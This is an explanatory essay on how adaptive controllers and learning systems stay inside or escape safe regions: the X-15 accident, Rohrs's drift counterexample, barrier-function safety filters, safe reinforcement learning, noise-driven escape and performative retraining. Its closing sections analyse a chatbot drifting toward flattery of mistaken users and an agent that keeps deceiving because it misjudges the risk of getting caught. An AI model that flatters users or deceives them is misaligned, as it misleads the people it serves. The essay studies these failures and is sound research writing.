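On 15 November 1967, an X-15 rocket plane broke up, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. Its adaptive controller had oscillated at high gain, which contributed to the accident. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

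*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, traces the trouble to electrical arcing, not to the controller. The arcing came from an experiment that nobody had tested for flight conditions, and it disturbed the aircraft's electrical system a minute after launch. The plane later went into a spin and came out of it into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the adaptive controller, which set its own gains, began to oscillate and drove the control surfaces back and forth between their limits. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds after that.

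Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from these oscillations destroyed the aircraft, and that the controller was known to oscillate near its maximum gain. They also say that ground control could very likely have saved the flight by aborting it when the first malfunctions appeared, and that the pilot would probably have prevented the oscillations by switching off the adaptive system. The X-15's gains did not follow the rule in the example above, so the accident is evidence about the danger of high gain but provides little evidence about slow drift.

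### Rohrs's counterexample

By the end of the 1970s, control theorists had proved that a wide range of adaptive controllers were stable. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) objected in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that all these proofs assumed the designer knew the controlled system's "relative degree", which is roughly the number of stages of lag between the control and the output. Every physical system has fast dynamics that break this assumption.

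The simulated system behaved almost like a single slow stage, but it also had a heavily damped pair of fast responses, about 15 times quicker, that the controller's design left out. The controller adjusted two gains, one on the measured output and one on the command, to make the system behave like a reference model. With the gains fixed at their starting values, the system would have been stable. At 16.1 radians per second, the lag around the loop was half a cycle.

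| Command | Disturbance at the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | None | No instability |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | Seems to settle, then unstable |
| 0 | 3.0 | Settles for a long time, then unstable |

In the two failures at 16.1 radians per second, as in the MIT rule's failure, the correction comes so late that it reinforces the error. The last two runs failed by drift. The learning rule multiplies the error by a measured signal and sums the product over time. If both contain the same sine wave, the product has a constant part, so the sum keeps growing. The gain on the output started at −0.65, and the published equations imply that the loop becomes unstable once the gain passes about −17. With a constant command, Rohrs and colleagues saw this drift at every disturbance frequency they tried. The time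 to instability was inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance, as in the one-equation example.

In an earlier report of the same title, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) wrote that the existing algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods of control unless someone fixed this reaction to disturbances. In the 1985 version, they softened this verdict and accepted the algorithms where a safety net, such as a stable backup controller, could take over.

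The journal printed a commentary by Åström, who thought the infinite growth in the learning rule was only part of the explanation. A constant command contains only enough information to determine one parameter, but this controller was adjusting two. Once the output is steady, only a weighted sum of the two gains affects the control, so disturbances can push the gains along a line without any visible effect. The two accounts seem compatible to me, because disturbances cause the drift and a constant command doesn't provide the information needed to correct it. Altın and Barton later showed a similar lack of robustness in adaptive iterative learning control, where a machine repeats a task and improves from one run to the next.

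### What the remedies cost

Engineers have several ways to stop the drift. The one-equation example, with its stability limit of 16.2, shows what each of them costs.

Leakage adds a term that pulls the gain back towards zero:

dk/dt = γx² − σk.

With σ = 0.01 and the same disturbance as before, k settles at about 5.3, far below the limit. The drawback is that the controller loses the gain it has learned. Without the disturbance, and starting from x = 1 and k = 0, the deviation nearly vanishes, but the gain then leaks away until it is below a, and the deviation grows again. At a time of about 210 it bursts to about 0.7. Smaller bursts follow, and x eventually settles at 0.1, whereas without leakage it would have gone to zero. Annaswamy and Fradkov point out that corrections of this kind are equivalent to regularisation in machine learning, which adds a penalty on parameter size to the loss.

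A dead zone switches learning off whenever the error is below a threshold, because the disturbance alone may cause errors that small. With a threshold of 0.1, k stops at about 11, since the stopping point is roughly a + d/threshold. Doubling the disturbance would take k to 21, which is past the limit. The designer therefore needs a reliable bound on the disturbance and has to accept any error smaller than the threshold.

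Engineers can cap the gain using a method called projection, which works however the disturbance affects the learning rule. The cap has to be higher than a and lower than the stability limit, which also depends on a. If the engineer knows only that a is between 0 and 2, any cap between 2 and 12.8 works. If a might be as large as 5, no cap works, because with the fast stages no gain is then both strong enough and stable.

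In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) proved that projection keeps a first-order system bounded for a class of neglected fast dynamics that includes Rohrs's. The result holds for any bounded command, informative or not. The designer must know a bound on a, and the fast dynamics must leave the loop stable at the cap for every value of a within that bound. The theorem does not cover outside disturbances, and the error, though bounded, may still be large. Projection has also worked on hardware. In *Adaptive Pressure Control for Use in Variable-Thrust Rocket Development*, Alan, Yildiz and Poyraz (2017) used it to prevent drift in a pressure controller that they tested on an industrial cold-air rig with a delay in its actuator.

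The remaining remedy is to give the system inputs varied enough to identify its parameters, a condition called persistent excitation. Let φ be the list of signals that multiply the parameters. The condition is that for some window length T and some α above zero,

∫ φφᵀ dτ ≥ αI

over every window from t to t + T, where I is the identity matrix. In other words, the signals must keep exploring every direction in parameter space by at least a fixed amount. In the one-equation example φ is just x, so the excitation dies away as the controller succeeds, and that is why k never has to find its correct value. When the condition holds and there is no disturbance, the parameters converge to their true values. Annaswamy and Fradkov report that with a disturbance, everything stays bounded if the level of excitation exceeds a fixed multiple of the largest disturbance. With too little excitation, there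 are cases in which the parameters drift to infinity.

The drawback is that someone has to keep disturbing a machine that the controller is supposed to hold steady. The Soviet engineer Feldbaum described this conflict between probing and caution in 1960, under the name of dual control. Probing can also be harmful. Rohrs and colleagues observe that the commands that destabilised their system count as exciting by the usual measure, so the variation has to be mainly at low frequencies, where the model is accurate. Åström's advice, which he summed up as "don't fit a model to bad data", was to monitor the excitation and, when there is too little, either add some or switch the adaptation off.

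A long period without trouble is therefore weak evidence that an adaptive controller is safe. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe how a system with too little excitation can track its target well while a disturbance shifts its parameters, until the error suddenly grows in a burst. The burst provides new information, the parameters readjust, and the error stays small until the next burst. They warn that a neural-network controller trained extensively under one set of conditions is highly prone to this when the conditions change, and they say that providing guarantees for that case is an open problem.

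## Barrier conditions: keeping a learner inside a region while it pursues another goal

Projection, the cap engineers put on an adaptive gain, doesn't change the learning rule until the gain reaches a limit, and then it blocks any further rise. Barrier conditions extend this idea to systems with many variables and to safe regions of almost any shape. They don't require the system to settle anywhere, so the learner can pursue whatever objective its designers chose. The barrier changes the learner's motion only when it would otherwise approach the edge of the region too fast.

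### Nagumo's condition

Let h be a function that is positive inside the safe region, zero on its edge and negative outside. In the 1940s the mathematician Mitio Nagumo proved that such a region is forward invariant exactly when the motion on the edge never points outward:

dh/dt ≥ 0 wherever h = 0.

As with Lyapunov's conditions, an engineer can check this from the law of motion alone, since dh/dt = ∇h · f(x). Ames and colleagues recount that other mathematicians rediscovered the result around 1970. In the 2000s, engineers arrived at much the same condition while trying to verify systems that mix continuous motion with sudden switches.

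The theorem holds only if the law of motion is smooth enough that each state leads to only one trajectory, and h has a nonzero slope everywhere on the edge of the region. The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose x is safe up to 0, the system moves to the right at speed 1, and h = −x³ describes the region. The slope of h at 0 is zero, so dh/dt is also zero there and the inequality holds, even though the system moves straight out of the region. With h = −x, which describes the same region, dh/dt is −1 and the check fails, as it should.

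Nagumo's condition applies only on the edge, which is awkward for controller design. A controller that acts only when the state reaches the edge has to change the motion abruptly there, and if it measures the state at intervals, the state may cross the edge between two measurements.

### A condition for the whole region

One could require dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere inside, but then the system could never move closer to the edge than it already is. Ames and colleagues use a weaker condition:

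dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. Now h may fall, but ever more slowly as it gets smaller, so h(t) is always at least h(0)e⁻ᵅᵗ and never reaches zero. They also prove a converse. If some controller can keep a bounded region invariant, then h meets a condition of this kind, though αh may have to give way to another increasing function of h. The condition therefore doesn't exclude any bounded region that a controller could keep safe.

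Outside the region, h is negative, so the same inequality makes h increase. If noise or an error in the model pushes the system out, the controller brings it back.

To enforce the condition, engineers use a safety filter. Let k be the intended motion, which may come from a training rule or a human pilot. At each moment the filter chooses the motion u that is closest to k among those that satisfy the condition. If the controller sets the velocity directly, so that dx/dt = u, and there is one constraint, the answer is

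u = k, if ∇h · k ≥ −αh,

u = k − (∇h · k + αh)∇h/|∇h|², otherwise.

The filter adds just enough inward motion to satisfy the inequality and leaves motion along the edge unchanged. With several constraints, a computer solves a small optimisation problem at every moment. Designers can add a Lyapunov condition to the same problem so the system also moves towards a target. In the version Ames and colleagues describe, the filter relaxes the Lyapunov condition when it conflicts with the barrier condition, so safety has priority over convergence.

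A safety filter can keep a system safe but destroy its liveness, meaning its ability to reach its target. For example, if a robot heads straight for a target on the far side of a wall, its intended motion at the wall points directly into the barrier, so the filter cancels all of it and the robot stands still. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) characterises such undesired equilibria, along with endless loops and trajectories that run off to infinity, for controllers that, without a filter, would reach their target from anywhere.

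### Safe gradient flow

In constrained optimisation, the intended motion is steepest descent on an objective f, and the region is the set of states that satisfy the constraints. *Control-Barrier-Function-Based Design of Gradient Flows for Constrained Nonlinear Programming* (Allibhoy and Cortés, 2022) applies the filter to this case. The resulting safe gradient flow always moves at the velocity closest to −∇f that satisfies the barrier condition for every constraint.

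Allibhoy and Cortés assume that at each point on the region's boundary, some direction leads inward with respect to every constraint that meets there, which rules out infinitely sharp cusps. Under this condition, the region is forward invariant, and trajectories that start just outside it converge to it. Inside the region, f never increases along a trajectory, and it stops decreasing only at points that meet the standard necessary conditions for a constrained minimum. Any minimum isolated from other such points attracts nearby trajectories within the region. Outside the region, f cannot serve as a Lyapunov function because it may have to increase for a trajectory to return. They therefore add a penalty for violated constraints to f and prove that the sum decreases.

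This helps anyone who may have to interrupt a learner, because its state satisfies the constraints whenever they stop it. Many other methods guarantee this only at the end.

The constant α determines how early the filter acts. As α grows, the safe gradient flow approaches the projected gradient flow, which ignores the constraints inside the region and, on the edge, removes the outward part of the gradient step. This makes the velocity change suddenly when the projected flow meets the edge, which safe gradient flow with a finite α avoids.

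The smallest example has one parameter θ, the objective (θ − 2)²/2 and the constraint that θ be at most 1. Steepest descent alone gives dθ/dt = 2 − θ. With h = 1 − θ, the barrier condition becomes dθ/dt ≤ α(1 − θ), so the filtered flow is

dθ/dt = min(2 − θ, α(1 − θ)).

For α = 4, the two expressions are equal at θ = 2/3. A learner that starts at 0 follows the ordinary gradient until it reaches that point at time 0.41. After that, its distance from the limit shrinks by a factor of e⁴, about 55, in each unit of time, and it converges to 1. Without the filter, it would have crossed the limit at time 0.69.

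A larger α lets the learner move freely over more of the region but makes training in finite steps harder to keep safe. A step of size s moves the learner at most sα(1 − θ) towards the limit, so it never crosses the limit if s is no more than 1/α, but it can overshoot with longer steps. Allibhoy and Cortés saw the same tendency in numerical trials, where the largest usable step shrank towards zero as α grew.

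A larger α reduces the effect of a disturbance. If something outside the model adds a constant 0.2 to dθ/dt, the learner comes to rest at 1 + 0.2/α, slightly beyond the limit.

| α | Filter acts from θ = | Largest step that never crosses the limit | Resting point with a push of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.25 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 0.889 | 0.10 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.01 | 1.002 |

*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives general conditions under which a relaxed, larger version of the original region stays invariant despite disturbances. In the example with α = 4, the relaxed region ends at 1.05. A designer who knows the largest possible disturbance can compensate by moving the filter's limit inward by as much as the relaxation extends the region.

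### Adding momentum

Training often uses momentum, and a learner with momentum can't stop instantly, so limiting its position isn't enough. In *Accelerated Safe Gradient Flow*, Gao and Martínez (2026) filter the acceleration instead. They require both h ≥ 0 and dh/dt ≥ −ch for a constant c, which limits how fast the learner may approach the edge from any given distance. If both conditions hold at the start, they hold from then on.

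Momentum speeds up convergence when the objective curves much more sharply in some directions than in others. If κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature, ordinary gradient flow converges at a rate proportional to 1/κ and the accelerated flow at a rate proportional to 1/√κ. Gao and Martínez prove that the accelerated flow keeps this faster rate even though the filter keeps altering the acceleration near the edge, provided that c equals 1/√κ and a second constant in the filter is large enough. In their two-dimensional test, κ was 100 and the filtered flow kept the rate of 0.1, compared with 0.01 for gradient flow without momentum. They also prove that the filter adds no undesired equilibria.

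The speed limit can be strict. With c = 0.1, a learner at distance 1 from a straight edge may approach it no faster than 0.1. If it starts faster, the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will stay inside the region. The theorem also requires a convex region and an objective shaped like a single bowl. The two-well potential and the loss of a typical neural network don't have that shape.

### A boundary in the wrong place

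In the example with α = 4, if the true limit is 0.9 but the designer believes it is 1, a learner that starts at 0 crosses the true limit at time 0.71 and comes to rest at 1. Every theorem about the flow still holds, but it applies to the region bounded by 1 rather than the one bounded by 0.9.

The error matters here because the objective pushes the learner to the boundary. If the minimum lay at 0.5, the learner would settle there, and it wouldn't matter whether the limit was 0.9 or 1. But people typically add a constraint because they expect the objective to conflict with it. In those cases optimisation brings the system to the boundary and holds it there, so a small error in the boundary causes a permanent violation.

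When a learner can choose among several directions, optimisation can also favour those whose limits have been overestimated. Suppose a learner could improve its objective equally well in ten directions, each with a true limit of 1, and the estimates of these limits have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the learner goes as far as the estimates allow in the direction with the highest estimated limit, it will end up about 0.15 beyond the true limit on average, even though the estimates are right on average.

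A safety margin helps if someone can bound the error. In the one-parameter example, moving the filter's limit to 0.9 modestly worsens the final value of the objective, from 0.5 to 0.605. But when the boundary comes from a trained classifier, the largest error may lie in a part of the space with no training examples, and then nobody knows how wide the margin should be.

### When the goal moves

A region can also stop being invariant because the objective changes, even if its boundary is exactly right. Liu, Wang and Manchester (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Neural ODEs with Guaranteed Safety and Stability*, studied this problem for robots that must reach different goal points within the same safe region. They describe the region by a smooth, invertible map g that turns it into a ball. For a goal x\*, the potential is

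V = λ|g(x) − g(x\*)|²/2,

where λ sets the speed. If g maps the goal to the centre of the ball, V has the same value all along the edge. Steepest descent then points inward everywhere on the edge, so the region is forward invariant. For any other goal V varies along the edge, and steepest descent can point outward.

A thin ellipse is enough to show the effect. Let the region be x² + 100y² ≤ 1, which becomes a disc when g stretches y tenfold. With λ = 1 and the goal at (x\*, y\*), steepest descent gives

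dx/dt = x\* − x,  dy/dt = 100(y\* − y).

With the goal at the centre, no trajectory leaves the ellipse. If the goal moves to (0, 0.09) and the system starts at (0.9, 0), the trajectory leaves the ellipse even though both points are inside it. The system is outside from about time 0.01 to 0.7, because y reaches its target while x has barely moved. Liu and colleagues give an example with a curved region, which trajectories also leave once the goal moves.

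Their remedy is natural gradient flow, which measures steepness by distances in the ball instead of distances in the original space:

dx/dt = −M⁻¹∇V,  with M = GᵀG,

where G is the Jacobian matrix of g. In the coordinates z = g(x) this becomes dz/dt = λ(z\* − z), so the system moves towards its goal in a straight line. A straight line between two points of a ball stays inside the ball, so the region is forward invariant for every goal inside it. In the ellipse example, x and y now approach their targets at the same rate, and x² + 100y² never exceeds its starting value of 0.81. A single barrier function, h = 1 − |g(x)|², covers every goal.

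The guarantee holds even when the goal moves. If the goal's speed never exceeds b, the system's distance from it eventually falls to about b/λ, multiplied by a factor that measures how much g distorts distances. In a test on a two-dimensional corridor, Liu and colleagues used 2,500 safe and 2,500 unsafe points to train a neural network to represent g. They used only one goal in training, but the system also followed safe paths to a different goal.

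The method requires a region without holes and a goal inside it, and the learned boundary is only as good as the sample points. If the goal lay outside the region, natural gradient flow would carry the system out, whereas a safety filter would hold it at the edge. The negative half of the result still matters for ordinary training, which follows gradients in the original parameters. A proof that a region is invariant under one objective doesn't apply to the next, whether the developers or the system changed the objective.

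### Reinforcement learning with Lyapunov certificates

A reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. It has to try actions whose effects it can't yet predict, and some may be dangerous. Researchers have used Lyapunov functions to limit this danger since the early 2000s, when Perkins and Barto used them to guarantee that a learning agent stays stable.

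*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) starts from a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is safe in some small region. A statistical model predicts the next state, with error bars. The method accepts a set where V ≤ c if V falls by a sufficient margin from every grid point in the set, even under the worst prediction within the error bars. Among the actions whose worst predicted outcome lies within the accepted set, the system then tries the one whose outcome is most uncertain. Each trial narrows the error bars, so more states pass the test and the set can grow.

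They tried this on a simulated inverted pendulum whose motor was too weak to recover once the pendulum leaned beyond a certain angle. The initial model had the wrong mass and ignored friction. After 50 data points the region was larger and the control much better, and the pendulum never fell. But the experiment used narrower error bars than the theorem requires, so the guarantee held with high probability for each state separately, not for all states jointly. Like the grid check of Richards and colleagues, the method is impractical when the state has many dimensions.

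*A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) defines safety differently, as a limit on the expected total of some cost over a whole run. Its Lyapunov function L is an upper bound on the expected cost still to come. At each state, L must be at least the immediate cost plus the expected value of L at the next state, and at the starting state L must not exceed the limit. The algorithm starts with a policy that meets the limit and considers only new policies that preserve these inequalities, so every update also meets the limit.

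In the test, an agent on a 25 by 25 grid had to reach a destination while hitting at most five obstacles on average. In the planning tests, where the algorithm knew the environment exactly, every policy it returned met the limit. Penalty-based methods, which subtract a charge for violations from the reward, began to exceed the limit as obstacles became denser. With neural networks and an unknown environment, policies stayed safe in the experiments once training had found a safe one, but the exact guarantee no longer applies because the networks only approximate L. The limit also applies only to the average, so a policy that hits ten obstacles in half its runs and none in the rest satisfies it. Such a policy would be unacceptable if a single collision were fatal.

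Later work has moved to larger simulations, including quadrotors and microgrids, according to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025). The key challenge for one approach, according to the review, is estimating the Lyapunov function's rate of change without a model of the system.

A more recent method guides an already trained agent without changing its parameters. *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (Han, Kim and Lee, 2026) uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, trained on recordings of other agents. Before acting, the agent generates several imagined trajectories. The method scores each state and action by surprisal, −ln p, where p is an estimate of how often the agent would visit them, so familiar situations score low. It first picks the trajectory with the lowest maximum score and uses part of it as an example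 to generate more trajectories. From these it picks the one on which the score most consistently stays level or falls. A short stretch of that trajectory then serves as an example for the agent to continue from in the real environment.

| Test | Measure | Original agent | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gymnasium, average of 12 tasks | Cost (safe below 1) | 1.18 | 0.895 |
| Safety Gymnasium, average of 12 tasks | Reward | 0.389 | 0.392 |
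| PointGoal1, one of the 12 tasks | Cost | 1.12 | 1.27 |
| Simulated humanoid, expert data | Failure rate | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Simulated hopper, medium-quality data | Failure rate | 1 | 1 |

The average cost fell below the limit with no loss of reward, but the cost rose in three of the twelve tasks, and three tasks stayed above the limit. An agent that imitated only safe demonstrations had a lower average cost, 0.602, but earned less than half the reward.

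As in the free energy principle, surprisal measures how unfamiliar a state is, not how harmful. Han and colleagues attribute their results partly to their recordings of experts, who mostly stayed in safe places. With recordings of reckless agents, the method would presumably favour recklessness. Han and colleagues also prove a bound on the probability that the chosen trajectory leaves the familiar region, and this bound shrinks towards zero as the agent imagines more trajectories. The bound has no term for the difference between the imagined environment and the real one, so imagining more trajectories can't correct an inaccurate model of the environment.

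### What all of these methods need

Forward invariance applies only to trajectories that begin inside the region. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume an initial safe policy, and Chow and colleagues' proofs assume a policy that already meets the budget. Safe gradient flow can bring a trajectory back from outside the region, but this doesn't undo any harm done before it returns.

A controller needs enough power to correct the system in time. A car travelling at 30 metres per second that can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres to stop. If it is 50 metres from a wall, it hasn't crashed yet, but braking can't prevent a crash. The region that a controller can keep invariant is therefore smaller than the set of states that are acceptable now. Ames and colleagues describe a way to find such a region, in which the designer chooses a backup manoeuvre, such as full braking, and sets h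 at each state to the smallest margin that would occur if the manoeuvre began there. This creates infinitely many constraints, one for each future moment. *Safety Filtering with an Infinite Number of Constraints* (Cohen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) identifies conditions under which Nagumo's theorem still reduces to barrier inequalities in such cases.

Checking the barrier condition requires a known boundary, defined by h, and a law of motion with bounded error, because the condition contains dh/dt. Robot engineers can often measure h, for example as the distance to a wall, but friction and wear make the law of motion uncertain. For a neural network's parameters, the difficulty is mostly in measuring h. Developers write the training rule, so they know how the parameters will move, apart from the randomness of the data, but they can't directly measure how far the parameters are from producing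 dishonest behaviour. The same is true of a language model's activations. Developers would have to estimate h from examples of good and bad behaviour, and training would then push the model towards places where the estimated safe region wrongly includes bad behaviour.

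## What the guarantees assume about the environment

An AI system's law of motion also depends on its environment, which includes the data it receives, the people who use it and the other systems it interacts with. Most of the proofs so far assume that the environment is fixed or that it only adds bounded disturbances that don't depend on the learner. Each of these assumptions fails in some system simple enough to analyze completely.

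### A landscape that tilts

Suppose a constant push a acts on the two-well learner, perhaps because the training data or the users' preferences have shifted:

dθ/dt = θ − θ³ + a.

The potential is now (θ² − 1)²/4 − aθ, so a negative a tilts the landscape towards the unsafe well. At a = −0.2, the floor of the safe well has moved from 1 to about 0.88 and the hilltop from 0 to 0.21. A learner that starts at 0.1 would have reached 1 at a = 0, but now it ends in the unsafe well. As a falls further, the floor and the hilltop move closer together until they meet near θ = 0.58, at a ≈ −0.385. Below that value of a there is no safe well, and every trajectory ends on the unsafe side.

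An observer may get little warning, because a settled learner stays above 0.58 right up to the threshold. Even at a = −0.4, the learner takes about 17 time units to slide from +1 to 0. It spends more than half of that time between 0.48 and 0.68, moving so slowly that it looks settled. If the push stops before the learner reaches 0, the learner returns to +1. If the push stops later, the learner stays in the unsafe well, and only a push of more than 0.385 in the other direction will bring it back.

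The learner recovers more slowly from small disturbances as the tilt approaches the threshold, which gives an earlier sign. On the level landscape, a small deviation from the floor shrinks at a rate of 2 per unit of time. The rate falls to 0.86 at a = −0.3 and to 0.19 at a = −0.38. If the tilt grew slowly enough, someone who nudged the learner from time to time and measured its recovery could detect the approaching threshold.

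Slow change therefore helps only while the well exists, because the learner can then follow the well's floor with a small lag. Language model training has no fixed landscape. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, points out that the data, the step size and the optimiser's scaling of each parameter all change during training, so the law of motion depends on time.

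### Noise that never stops

A constant disturbance can make an adaptive controller's gain drift until the machine becomes unstable. Random noise is a danger even when it averages to zero. On the level landscape, write the noisy motion as

dθ = (θ − θ³)dt + √(2ε) dW,

where W is Brownian motion, the path of a particle that countless tiny independent collisions push about, and ε is the strength of the noise. Sooner or later a run of pushes in the same direction carries the learner over the hilltop. The physicist Hendrik Kramers estimated how long this takes in 1940. In the form that Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, gives for one variable, the mean time to cross to the other well is about

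2π / √(V″(floor) · |V″(hilltop)|) · exp(barrier height/ε),

where V″ is the curvature of the potential. The two curvatures here are 2 and −1 and the barrier height is 0.25, so the mean time is about 4.44·exp(0.25/ε). That is 54 time units for ε = 0.1, 660 for ε = 0.05 and 98,000 for ε = 0.025. The formula is accurate only when the noise is small compared with the barrier, so the first figure is rough.

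A basin therefore holds a learner only for a limited time, and that time is very sensitive to the landscape. At ε = 0.025, a push of a = −0.1 cuts the mean escape time from 98,000 to about 2,700, and a push of a = −0.2 cuts it to about 150. In both cases the safe well still exists, and a proof that ignored the noise would still hold.

When the noise is small, the exit time has a nearly exponential distribution. The learner has about a 10% chance of leaving within the first tenth of the mean time, and a learner that has stayed in the well for years is no less likely to leave tomorrow than one that has just settled there. With 1,000 copies under independent noise at ε = 0.025, the first would cross after about 98 time units on average. Berglund also describes a generalisation to flows without a potential, such as those of interacting learners. The minimum action over all paths out of the basin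 then replaces the barrier height, where action measures how hard the noise must push against the flow along a path.

The noise in real training differs from Brownian noise. In stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, each step follows the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of examples. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues, 2026) describes this as motion without external noise in a landscape that changes at every step. The random part of each step is proportional to the step size, whereas the usual Brownian approximation makes it proportional to the square root of the step size.

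The difference between the Brownian approximation and the actual updates can determine whether training settles. Suppose each batch gives a bowl-shaped loss whose curvature averages 1 but varies between batches with a variance of 1.5. At a step size of 1, the approximation predicts that the learner will fluctuate around the minimum with a fixed spread. Under the actual updates, its mean squared distance from the minimum grows by more than half at every step.

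Ignashin and colleagues also find that the learner keeps wandering along directions where the loss is nearly flat, with a variance that grows in proportion to the number of steps. Their derivation assumes that the gradient noise is roughly proportional to the curvature, which has been observed but not proved, but they saw the predicted split between confined and wandering directions in vision and language models. The flat directions may matter most for safety. The chatbot whose loss was zero all along the line from accurate answers to flattery has one such direction. If the noise pushes it even slightly along that line, it can drift towards flattery while its loss stays at zero.

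Training noise also varies with position and direction. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), it is strongest where the loss curves most, so it tends to push the learner out of sharp minima and let it settle in flat ones. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) derives the same preference for flat minima in a model with one sharp valley and one flat one. If the safe behaviour lies in the sharper valley, the noise tends to push the learner away from it, and an estimate based on barrier height alone will overstate how long the learner stays.

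Rare, very large pushes would also change how long the learner stays in a well. Suppose the chance of a push larger than r falls only like r^−α. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) notes that the learner may then leave a well in a single jump. The waiting time grows like w^α, where w is the width of the well, and no longer depends on the height of the barrier. For α = 1.5, doubling the width lengthens the wait less than threefold. Researchers disagree about whether training noise behaves this way. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* mentions that the large gradients people have measured might instead come from noise whose size depends on position or, in language models, from the very uneven frequencies of words.

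### Data that respond to the learner

A bank's model predicts that an applicant is likely to default, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such predictions performative in *Performative Prediction* (2020). The usual response to the resulting shift in the data is to retrain the model, and the paper gives conditions under which repeated retraining converges.

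One number is enough to show the problem. Suppose a model predicts an outcome θ, and the prediction changes the outcome to μ + sθ. Here μ is what would happen without any influence, and s measures how strongly the outcome responds. Retraining fits the model to the new outcome:

θ(next) = μ + sθ.

The only prediction that matches the outcome it produces is μ/(1 − s). Each round of retraining multiplies the difference between the current prediction and this value by s, so the predictions converge only if |s| is below 1. If s is 1.1, as it might be for a strongly self-fulfilling prediction, the difference grows by 10% each round. If drivers avoid every road that a model predicts will be congested, s is negative, and at s = −1 the predictions alternate forever between two wrong values. Yet every round of retraining meets its objective, because the model fits the latest data perfectly.

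The general condition uses three quantities. Let r limit how much the data respond, so that moving the parameters by a distance δ shifts the distribution of data by at most rδ. (Perdomo and colleagues measure the shift by the smallest average distance that one must move the data points to turn one distribution into the other.) Let γ be the least curvature of the loss in the parameters, and let β limit how fast the gradient changes when either the data or the parameters change. If γ is above zero and

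r < γ/β,

retraining converges to a single stable point. The reason is short. If the parameters move by δ, the data shift by at most rδ and the gradient changes by at most βrδ. Since the loss curves by at least γ, its minimum then moves by at most βrδ/γ, which is less than δ. Each round therefore moves the parameters less than the one before. With squared error, γ and β are equal, which gives the condition |s| < 1.

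Weak feedback alone does not guarantee convergence. In a counterexample from Perdomo and colleagues, the loss is yθ, where θ lies between −1 and 1, and the data depend on θ so that y is a small positive multiple of it. Retraining from any positive θ gives −1, the next round gives +1, and the parameter keeps alternating between the two, however small the multiple is. This loss is a straight line in θ, so γ is zero. The losses of neural networks have flat and downward-curving directions, so the theorem doesn't cover them either. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence for some losses of this kind, but under different assumptions about how the data respond.

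*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) suggests a practical remedy. If at least a fraction α of the data doesn't depend on the model, the limit on r rises to γ/((1 − α)β). When half of the data come from a source the model can't influence, the rest can respond twice as strongly without exceeding the limit.

The stable point need not be the one with the lowest loss. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. With μ = 0.2 and s = 0.25, retraining settles at θ = 0.27, but the loss is lowest at θ = 0.4, because more extreme predictions make the coin more biased and so easier to predict. If the coin stands for people's choices, a learner that accounted for its own influence would reduce its loss by making people more predictable, and developers may consider that worse than instability.

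### A truth the system cannot represent

Retraining finds the best model among those the system can represent, which may not include the true one. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses a theory by the economists Esponda and Pouzo to work out how a rational agent behaves when the true model is missing. The agent chooses the model that best fits the data its own behaviour produces, then takes the action that looks best under that model. If that action keeps producing data that justify it, the behaviour is stable, even though a better-informed agent would change it.

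Their main example is a chatbot that can either agree with a mistaken user or correct them. Users approve of agreement with probability p_S and of honesty with probability p_H. The chatbot's models all assume that these probabilities add up to 1, so it can't conceive of users who like both. If it agrees with users in a share π of its answers, its best estimate of the chance that agreement earns approval is

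b = π·p_S + (1 − π)(1 − p_H),

and it prefers to agree whenever b is above 0.5.

Suppose agreement gets 60% approval (p_S = 0.6) and honesty gets 90% (p_H = 0.9). A chatbot with a correct model would choose honesty because it gets more approval. But a chatbot that always agrees gets 60% approval, estimates that honesty would get 40%, and keeps agreeing. A chatbot that is always honest stays honest. The boundary between the two outcomes is at π = 0.8, where π is the probability that the chatbot agrees. Lowering approval for agreement below 50% would make the chatbot that always agrees switch to honesty. Raising approval for honesty to 100% would not, because that chatbot never gives an honest answer and so never receives the higher approval.

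If p_H and p_S are both below 0.5, neither behaviour works well enough to last, and the chatbot switches back and forth. Xu and colleagues prove that p_H > 0.5 > p_S is necessary and sufficient for honesty to be the only behaviour that can last. For a chatbot that can represent the truth, p_H > p_S would be enough.

A second model concerns deception. In the version tested, honesty yields 10, successful deception yields 100 and getting caught yields −100, so deception is worthwhile only if the risk of getting caught is below 0.45. Suppose the agent's estimate of that risk can't go above 0.1 when the true risk is 0.9. Each deception then loses 80 on average, but the agent keeps expecting to gain 80, because its estimate rises to 0.1 and stays there regardless of further evidence. An agent whose estimate can't go below 0.45 always stays honest, even if nobody ever checks. If the estimate can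 fall on either side of 0.45, honesty can persist, but deception can also return, because an agent that never deceives learns nothing about the risk.

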